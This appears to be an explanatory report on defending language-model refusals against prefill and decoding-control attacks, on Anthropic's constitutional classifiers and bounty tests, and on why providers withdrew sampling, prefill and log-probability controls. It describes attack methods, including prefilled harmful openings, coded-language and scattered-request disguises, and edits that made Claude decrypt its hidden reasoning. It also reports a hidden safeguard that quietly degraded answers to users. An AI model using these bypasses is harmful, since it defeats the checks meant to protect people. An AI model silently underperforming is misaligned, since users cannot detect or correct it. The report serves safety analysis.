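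An operator can also compare several settings and certify those that meet a target, but the allowance for error has to cover all of them. Splitting a 5% allowance equally among ten settings leaves 0.5% for each, which makes each one harder to certify.

The certificate covers average risk as measured by the guard model. If the guard model misses every harmful reply in some language, the certificate can show very low risk for that language. The certificate also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample. Attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts, so a 1% risk limit for ordinary traffic doesn't mean that attacks succeed only 1% of the time.

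Kang and colleagues also prove that, without the noise step, the decoder produces the replies the model would have written, in the same proportions, except for those the guard model rejects. They assume that if the guard model rejects a partial reply, it would also reject the finished one. That assumption can fail in ordinary use. A reply might quote a fraudulent email and then explain how to recognise it, and the decoder would delete the quotation before the model wrote the explanation.

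### Restarting the model's turn partway through a reply

Any-Depth Alignment is the only one of these methods whose developers tested it extensively against users who write the start of the reply. Zhang and colleagues introduced it alongside their tests of long prefills. The method relies on the assistant header, the markers in the chat template that open the model's turn. In safety training, refusals nearly always come straight after this header, so the model's assessment of whether to refuse becomes concentrated there. Reinserting the header partway through a harmful reply triggers a new assessment, which takes into account the harmful text generated so far.

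Measurements of hidden states support this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, states from harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the end of the user's message. Further into the reply, the two groups separated more clearly at a re-inserted header but became more mixed at the last ordinary token. In Gemma-2, features linked to refusal stayed almost inactive during a harmful passage and became active at the re-inserted header.

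The header may also help by ending the harmful turn, so the model no longer has unfinished text to continue. A partial-turn prefill would then be more like a fabricated turn, which Anthropic describes as less powerful.

The method has two versions. In the "rethinking" version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the reply. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

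The probe version doesn't generate any extra text. It inserts the header in the same way, reads the hidden state $h$ at one of its tokens and calculates

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. On separate conversations of the same kinds, it was right more than 99.5% of the time.

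They then supplied up to 2,500 tokens of harmful replies to nine open-weight models, using four sets of requests. The probe stopped almost 100% of the replies at every length. The results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 supplied tokens show how the methods compare, with ranges across the four sets:

| Defence | Replies refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% |
| Re-inserted header, rethinking version | 79–94% |
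| Re-inserted header, probe version | 99.7–100% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate classifier from IBM | 96–99.6% |

Recovery training used up to 100 harmful tokens, and it still helped at 500, but much less reliably. The probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless XSTest requests, and the rethinking version did so on 6.2%.

The prefill results may overstate how well the probe works. The harmful conversations in its training data and the harmful text in the tests both came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had retrained to comply, while the harmless conversations came from elsewhere. The probe could therefore have learned partly to recognise that model's style. Style can't fully explain the results, because the probe also worked when the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. Across four text-only attacks on AdvBench requests, the probe cut the average success rate from 76.5%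 to 2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 98% to 2% on Ministral-8B.

The rethinking version reduced those rates only to 19.5% and 60%. It depends on the model writing a refusal, so it can't help much when a model rarely refuses. The probe needs only a sign of harm in the hidden state. Granite Guardian did slightly better than the probe, at 0.5% and 0%, but had to process the whole reply. At 10,000 tokens, such a check took nearly 500 milliseconds and used 938 megabytes of memory, compared with about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes for the probe.

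Further training of the model can weaken the probe. After Gemma-2-9B was trained for 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped over 99% of the model's replies after 100-token prefills. But AutoDAN, an attack that searches for persuasive wording, succeeded 44% of the time, up from 2%. An operator who lets customers fine-tune a model would need to retest the probe afterwards, and probably retrain it.

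Zhang and colleagues could try only the rethinking version on Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic's API returns text but not hidden states. They couldn't insert the header directly, so they added a nearly empty assistant message after the harmful text, which made the chat template insert one. Without the header, the refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15% as the supplied text grew towards 2,500 tokens, but with it the rate was at least 90% at every length. Anthropic could test the probe version, since it has access to the hidden states.

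### Who has to run the decoder

All of these methods assume that the operator controls decoding, even if the user controls some settings. The safety step also has to come last. If the software applied SafeDecoding's shift before the user's logit bias, the user could cancel the shift. A grammar can also conflict with a value filter by excluding every token that the filter would accept. When no candidate passes, Einbinder and colleagues' software takes the one with the highest estimated value, which may still be unsafe. An operator who accepts user-written grammars would need to let the safety check end the reply, even if that breaks the format.

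A hidden-state monitor is harder to get around at levels 1 to 4. Like an output filter, it examines whatever text decoding produces, so biases and grammars don't disable it.

At level 5, the user can disable the checks or remove the inserted headers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. SingProbe's 29 public versions are useful to a company that hosts a supported model for others, but someone who downloads the model doesn't have to install the probe.

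## Why do providers check inputs and outputs outside the model?

Besides training models to refuse, providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run separate classifiers that block a conversation if it looks dangerous. The case for relying on them has three steps:

1. An output check judges the text itself, whatever decoding settings produced it.
2. Users can't reconfigure the check, because it runs on the provider's servers and no API setting reaches it.
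3. The provider can update the check when someone finds a way past it, without retraining the model it protects.

If all three hold, the model's own refusals don't have to survive every decoding control, though people disagree about whether this makes prefill safe to offer.

### Testing the three steps

The first step works well when the harmful text is undisguised. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a separate IBM classifier caught nearly all of the harmful prefills that Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse. But an attacker who knows a classifier will check the reply can try to disguise the harmful text in it.

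In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of disguise that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In one, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in coded language, which a classifier may misread if it sees the reply without the message that set up the code.

Disguise makes the model's answers less accurate, because the model has to do two jobs at once. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the gap between the two scores, since it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

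A classifier that reads the reply together with the user's message can decode much of this. It still can't detect harm that isn't visible in any single conversation, such as a dangerous project split into innocent-looking questions and spread over several accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days partly to look for attacks that run across many requests.

Changing the decoding settings does not change a classifier that runs outside the model, but users can still learn how the classifier behaves by sending it requests and seeing which ones it blocks. The software around the classifier can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report, received while testing an early system, that seemed to show a complete bypass. The classifier had flagged the text, but a deployment mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens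 after the flag.

The third step depends on how the check works. A classifier that reads only text can protect any model. But many newer systems also use probes that read the protected model's activations, and developers must retrain these probes for each model. Updates can also make false alarms more common, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How Anthropic built its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", here a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmless list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products, and the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such lists into training data:

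1. A model without safety training writes requests on every topic, along with harmless and harmful replies.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.
3. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune language models on the results, together with ordinary harmless conversations that teach them what to leave alone.

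A classifier needs the harmless list as well as the harmful one, because otherwise it could learn to block chemistry in general. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate new data.

The system used an input classifier to check the user's message and an output classifier to check the reply as the model wrote it. After every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the whole reply would be harmful, and the software stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore watch the text appear without waiting for a check at the end.

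Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No participant got more than six questions answered in full detail, even across all of that participant's reports.

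Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. The steps are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a trick that works on one question often works on a similar one.

However, the system in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the result shows what classifiers can do when false alarms are given little weight. Some of the attackers' apparent successes were also doubtful, because the strongest reports mostly exploited the automated grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics.

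Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. But this version covered only chemical weapons. With the broader list from the human test, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

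One participant eventually broke through all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025, after participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages, The Decoder reported. Anthropic later wrote that its bounty programme for the first generation of the system had produced one universal jailbreak.

### A cheap check first, then an expensive one

The 2026 successor replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply in the context of the user's message. This made coded language harder to use but increased the compute needed for checking by half. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first check that, as in TrajGuard, is used only to select what to examine more closely.

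In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe on the activations of the model that is writing the reply. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation and the software combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher score means more danger. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, so the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

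Training the probe posed a problem, because the labels cover whole conversations and the probe has to judge after every token. Suppose a harmful reply and a harmless one share the same innocent first paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

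where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and $\tau$ was set to 1. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can call the opening paragraph harmless without any real penalty, and a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot.

Human testers then attacked each design. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

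| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. If the first system adds about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the last one adds less than 1%. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

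The evidence for better security is also weak, because testers found so few attacks. If the final system let attacks through at the same rate as the first, testers would still have found at most one in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and needed 30 hours to find the one attack. None of them found a jailbreak that made the system answer all eight questions at half the usual detail. The third system in the table had passed the same test, but experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for it.

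### When two layers fail together

Providers keep both trained refusals and classifiers because one may catch what the other misses. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{training fails}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{training fails})$$

Suppose training fails on 5% of attacks, and a classifier missed 2% of attacks in a separate test. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1% of attacks. But the attacks that get past training may be well disguised, and those are also the hardest for a classifier to detect. If the classifier misses half of them, both layers fail on 2.5% of attacks, which is 25 times as many. The classifier would then miss at least 2.5% of all attacks, compared with 2% in its separate test, so that test must have used easier attacks.

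Sharma and colleagues tested these safeguards on a sample of prompts from the human testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore missed about one in seven of the attacks that had got past training, and the output classifier missed a quarter of those that remained. The testers had often softened their questions to get past the safeguards, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

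A second layer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their external classifier agreed less about which attacks were dangerous than two external classifiers did, although all learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They chose the best mix for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which somewhat overstates how well every combination works, but an equal mix of probe and classifier did nearly as well.

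### Why a small false-alarm rate blocks so many people

Most chatbot users have no interest in weapons, so even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. If it also catches 98 of the harmful ones, only about one in eleven blocked requests is harmful. Halving the false-alarm rate raises this to about one in six.

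The same arithmetic explains the value of a first check that uses little compute. In a trial on a month of real traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it, and customers never saw those false alarms.

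False alarms also add up over a long piece of work. If an AI agent makes 50 requests in a session, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it has a 4.9% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms cluster by subject, so a biologist may get them every day even if a novelist never does. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals increased more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, where they rose by 0.38 percentage points.

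### What a blocked customer receives

Passing a blocked request to a less capable model can make false alarms less disruptive, and Claude Opus 5.5 supports this. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response instead of an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response lists "refusal" as the reason the output stopped, usually with a short explanation and a category such as cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models or attempts to extract the model's private reasoning.

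The refusal can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through a reply. If it arrives partway through, Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it.

A developer can then send the request to another model in one of three ways:

- The API does it automatically, using the model that Anthropic recommends for that category or up to three that the developer has chosen.
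- Anthropic's software library does it on the developer's side.
- The developer writes the retry.

The response names the model that answered, so the developer knows about the switch. Some categories have no recommended substitute, so requests in those categories remain refused. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the automatic switch, so an overloaded server doesn't send customers to a weaker model without their asking. After a switch, the API can send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, which avoids paying for predictable refusals.

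If the classifier stops a reply that is already streaming, the substitute model continues from the text written so far. This resembles a prefill, except that another model wrote the opening, so safety then depends on the substitute's own training and classifiers.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from testing the classifiers at scale. As of September 2026, it did this only in the three categories where it had measured few false alarms: biology, competing AI models and extracting reasoning. Cyber refusals were free unless the model had already started to reply, presumably because too many of them were mistakes.

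### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of vetted partners, had the same weights but fewer safeguards. The public version's protection against advanced hacking therefore came largely from the serving layer. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

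Anthropic reported strong but mixed test results. The cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs in a test of writing software exploits, but only after an average of 27 turns. An automated attacker that could rewind and retry completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8. In a public bounty on a similar system, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one.

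The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that drew out single answers to offensive hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes complete several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably finish a long one. Another tester had tried 30 publicly known techniques on single requests, and none worked, so results against published attacks were a poor guide to what skilled people could do with new ones.

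The classifiers also blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's head of product acknowledging that the classifiers might block some benign requests at first.

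### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic used a different safeguard for requests about building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective and didn't tell the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage of the original system card that disclosed this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

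Many AI researchers objected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, traces part of the anger to Anthropic withholding its newest capabilities from AI research in particular. Secrecy also made errors worse, because a customer who sees a refusal can complain, reword the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame their own code. Outsiders also can't count a hidden safeguard's false alarms.

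Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden one could ship sooner and target requests more narrowly. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Its apps now visibly send flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, and API customers get a refusal with a reason. Every visible refusal does give an attacker information, so the argument for secrecy had some force. But it also implies that the safeguard might not have withstood users who knew when it was acting.

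### The reported bypass and the government's order

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

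Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow bypass didn't justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to other companies would essentially stop them from releasing new models. At launch, it had said that it couldn't make the safeguards perfect, and that it aimed to make broad jailbreaks require a lot of effort and to catch them quickly through monitoring.

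The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

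If so, the bypass exposed little that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic attributes this to a deliberate "safety margin", which means setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This over-blocking annoyed customers, but it meant that a technique that got slightly past the classifiers reached only routine defensive work. This account comes from the company that sells the model, though Anthropic says researchers at the US Department of Commerce tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

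The repair is good evidence that a provider can update classifiers quickly. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle new ones. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which are among the model's most common uses.

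The bypass used only prompting, so removing decoding controls wouldn't have prevented it. It also doesn't show whether those controls would have made the classifiers easier to bypass.

The dispute also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the technique that took Fable 5 offline would score low on how much it adds to existing tools.

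## Which decoding controls have API providers withdrawn, and why?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have removed decoding controls from their newer models. For example, customers can no longer choose the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most removals came in 2026, usually when a new model launched, so an older model often still accepts settings that its successor rejects. The companies have explained few of these changes.

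A provider could have any of four reasons for withdrawing a control:

- to prevent misuse, because the control helps users get past refusals;
- to protect secrets, because the control exposes scores that outsiders can use to work out part of the model;
- to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs;
- to keep a reasoning model close to the settings its developer used in training, because other settings make its answers worse.

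One change can have several of these effects, so a safety benefit doesn't show that the provider made the change for safety. For example, fixing the temperature at 1 stops users from raising it to make a harmful opening more likely, even if the provider only wanted better answers to mathematics questions.

The benefit is also limited in this case, because decoding at temperature 1 is still random and a user can try the same request many times.

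### OpenAI's limits on reasoning models

OpenAI introduced one of its early restrictions to keep details of its models secret. In 2024, researchers showed that users could work out part of a production model by combining logit bias with log probabilities. OpenAI responded by limiting the use of the two features together, though developers could still use each one separately.

OpenAI went further with its reasoning models and dropped whole features. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, no reasoning model had offered log probabilities since o1-preview, released in September 2024. OpenAI warns in its API reference that support for a parameter can depend on the model, particularly among newer reasoning models, and sends developers to a separate guide. One developer complained in *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors* that the reference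 didn't make clear which models don't accept temperature or logit bias, so everyone had to find out by trial and error.

Those trials agree about temperature. The same developer found that the o3, o4 and GPT-5 families accept only a value of 1, and an error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* confirms this for GPT-5 nano. There is less evidence on logit bias. *openai chat completions*, a third-party reference page, lists it among the parameters that reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 reject. A developer who tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a GPT-5 variant that doesn't reason, found that it accepted temperature and logit bias but not log probabilities. So in that generation, OpenAI seems to have restricted temperature and logit bias only in reasoning models, but it withheld log probabilities from both kinds.

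Log probabilities then partly returned. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, including with reasoning turned off. One tester got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but requests for two or more from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, so the error looks like a fault that OpenAI repaired, at least on that model. A failed request is therefore weak evidence that a provider has withdrawn a feature.

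According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't support custom values for temperature or top-p and doesn't return log probabilities. It also lacks the setting that turned reasoning off, so developers can't use that to get these controls back. The changelog entry gives no reason for these limits and doesn't mention logit bias.

OpenAI's chat API had no comparable prefill feature to withdraw. The API reference describes assistant messages as ones the model has already sent, and includes no option for having the model continue an unfinished one. Customers can still fabricate turns by including complete assistant messages in the history.

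Older models still offer some features that newer ones have lost. The developer who asked about log probabilities had been getting them from GPT-4o before switching to GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI's reference still lists GPT-4o with no shutdown date. A user who needs log probabilities can get them from a weaker model, which would usually be less useful for causing serious harm.

### Anthropic's removals, model by model

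Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a much more complete record. The main changes to what a customer can control were:

1. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefill.
2. On 16 April, it launched Opus 4.7, which rejects any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default.
3. On 9 June, it launched Fable 5, on which customers can't turn reasoning off.
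4. On 1 September, it launched Fable 5.1, which also rejects forced tool calls.
5. On 22 September, it extended the limits on reasoning and tool calls to its Opus line with Opus 5.5.

Anthropic gives no reason for any of these five changes in the release notes. As recently as January 2025, it had extended prefill to requests that use tools. It made its schema feature, structured outputs, generally available on 29 January 2026, a week before it launched Opus 4.6 without prefill. Developers who used prefill to get valid JSON, a common use, therefore had a replacement, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic removed prefill.

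Reasoning doesn't fully explain why Anthropic removed prefill from Opus 4.6 either. Prefilling an answer makes a model skip its reasoning, which is a problem if the model always reasons first. But Anthropic described extended reasoning on Opus 4.6 as optional, so the company could have kept accepting prefills when reasoning was off. Its grading instructions for audits of the model show that it knew the removal limited misuse, but they don't show that it removed prefill for that reason.

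In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 on all its models to improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls. The new default excludes unlikely tokens that together held up to 0.9% of the probability at each step, which could mean about nine tokens in a 1,000-token reply. Quality may also have been a reason for removing the sampling settings in 2026, but Anthropic didn't repeat that explanation then.

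Fixed sampling settings can also help with watermarking, which identifies text as AI-generated. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts custom sampling settings, might not carry its watermark if a customer changes them. Anthropic doesn't present this as a reason for removing the settings from other models, but the benefit is unrelated to refusals, which is another reason not to assume a safety motive.

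Removing forced tool calls more clearly affects refusals, because a forced call kept the model from answering in ordinary text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to let the model decide whether to call a tool, and to use a strict mode that guarantees the inputs of any call fit the schema. The model can therefore explain a refusal in words again. Anthropic gives no reason for the change on that page.

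These limits vary across Anthropic's newer models. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced tool calls, but customers can still turn off the reasoning it does before replying if they set its effort level to high or below. Haiku 5.5 returns errors for prefill and custom sampling settings, which its predecessor Haiku 4.5 accepted.

Customers also keep some control over the output. The error message for prefill, quoted in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, is "The conversation must end with a user message." The rule restricts only the last message, so customers can still write earlier ones in Claude's name. They can also require the output to fit a schema. Anthropic has therefore narrowed but not ended level 4 control, in which the user dictates part of the output.

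### Preserved thinking

Anthropic has explained one restriction in detail. Preserved thinking limits what customers can do with a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't show customers the raw reasoning of its newer models. Its API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", and the customer's software sends this back with the next message so that the model can build on its earlier work. Preserved thinking adds a check to that exchange:

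1. The model reasons and answers, and the API returns the answer with an encrypted block.
2. The customer's software adds a new message and sends the whole conversation back.
3. The API checks whether anything before the block has changed, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message.
4. If nothing has changed, the model can read the block. Otherwise the API rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the block and lets the model answer without it.

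Suppose a conversation contains a question, a thinking block, an answer and a second question. The thinking block still passes the check if the customer adds a third question, but not if the customer rewords the first.

Anthropic says in its help article *Preserved thinking* that it introduced the check to protect against distillation. It had encrypted the blocks for the same reason, but users could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before a block. Reasoning is valuable for training a rival model because it shows how to solve a problem, whereas the answer may be a single number.

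Anthropic also argues that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities without Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Any resulting misuse would involve another developer's model, and the check isn't designed to stop a user from getting a harmful answer from Claude.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it enforces the check only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw distillation abuse most concentrated among new accounts. It says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, it extended enforcement to every account. Anthropic's explanation includes no figures on how much distillation the check prevents, and a rival could still train on the visible answers.

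Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes two other limits on thinking blocks. First, each model can read reasoning from only some of the others. Opus 5.5, for example, can't read blocks from Fable 5.1. So if a classifier stops a request and a weaker model takes over, the substitute answers without the first model's reasoning. Second, blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Anthropic says this protects private information if someone leaks a transcript and makes it harder for distillers to move their material to a new account after a ban.

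Customers can still fabricate turns. The documentation explicitly allows them to add a turn written by another company's model, as long as it goes at the end of the existing conversation, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. They can also remove the thinking blocks and edit the history.

The check may still help protect refusals. Reasoning models partly decide whether to refuse while they reason, so reasoning copied from a harmless conversation into a harmful one might make a refusal less likely. On the models and accounts where Anthropic enforces the check, the API would reject the copied reasoning or drop it before it reached the model.

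OpenAI and Google also have rules about returning reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026, changes how its API preserves reasoning when a customer edits the start of a conversation, but the changelog gives no reason. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes encrypted "thought signatures", which customers must return exactly as they received them. The API rejects some tool-using requests if a signature is missing. Google's stated purpose is to keep the model's reasoning intact between requests, not to prevent distillation.

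### Google's removal of sampling settings and prefill

Google gives the clearest performance argument for leaving sampling settings alone. Its Gemini 3 guide warns that setting the temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

A low temperature can trap a model in a loop. Suppose a model has started repeating itself, and at each step has a 60% chance of repeating and a 40% chance of moving on. At a temperature of 1, the probability that it repeats ten more times in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of repeating rise from 1.5 to $1.5^2$, or 2.25, so the chance of each repetition is 69% and the probability of ten more in a row is 2.5%. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the more likely option, so it never leaves the loop.

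High temperatures cause a different problem in long reasoning. Suppose that at temperature 1, each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a token that ruins the argument. Over 5,000 tokens, the chance of at least one such error is 4.9%. If there are only two options at each step, a temperature of 1.5 raises the odds to the power 2/3, so the chance of an error at each step becomes about 1 in 2,150. The reasoning then fails about 90% of the time. These figures overstate the damage because a real model can notice and correct some of its mistakes, but even a modest change in temperature can matter over thousands of tokens.

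Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its guide to those models says that the API now ignores the three settings and that future model generations will return an error if a request includes them. The guide also says that the API rejects any request whose last non-empty turn belongs to the model, which rules out prefill. Both rules apply to the two new models and all later Gemini releases. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* again tells developers to remove the three settings and prefill.

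The guide gives no reason for either change. The earlier warning about low temperatures may help explain why Google removed the sampling settings, but it has no bearing on prefill. As replacements, the guide suggests written instructions and, for developers who used prefill to get JSON, structured outputs.

The removals can also affect customers who haven't chosen to switch models. On 8 October, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a program that had relied on a low temperature would run at the default even if its code hadn't changed. In September, Google had restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before.

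Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still let customers adjust how much a model reasons. Google introduced its version with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*), and OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar effort settings. These settings affect cost, speed and quality, but don't let the user choose which tokens are eligible or change their relative scores.

### Intermediaries and open-weight models

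Some services ignore a withdrawn setting instead of returning an error, which can mislead people who test safeguards. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many providers, accepts temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 but discards them. Google does the same for Gemini 3.6 Flash on its cloud platform, although custom penalties on repeated words cause an error there, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

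Suppose a researcher uses such a service to compare refusals at temperatures of 0 and 1. Both sets of replies come from the same distribution, so any difference is due to chance. The researcher might conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model's refusals, even though the temperature never changed. If the service had returned an error, the researcher would have noticed the problem immediately.

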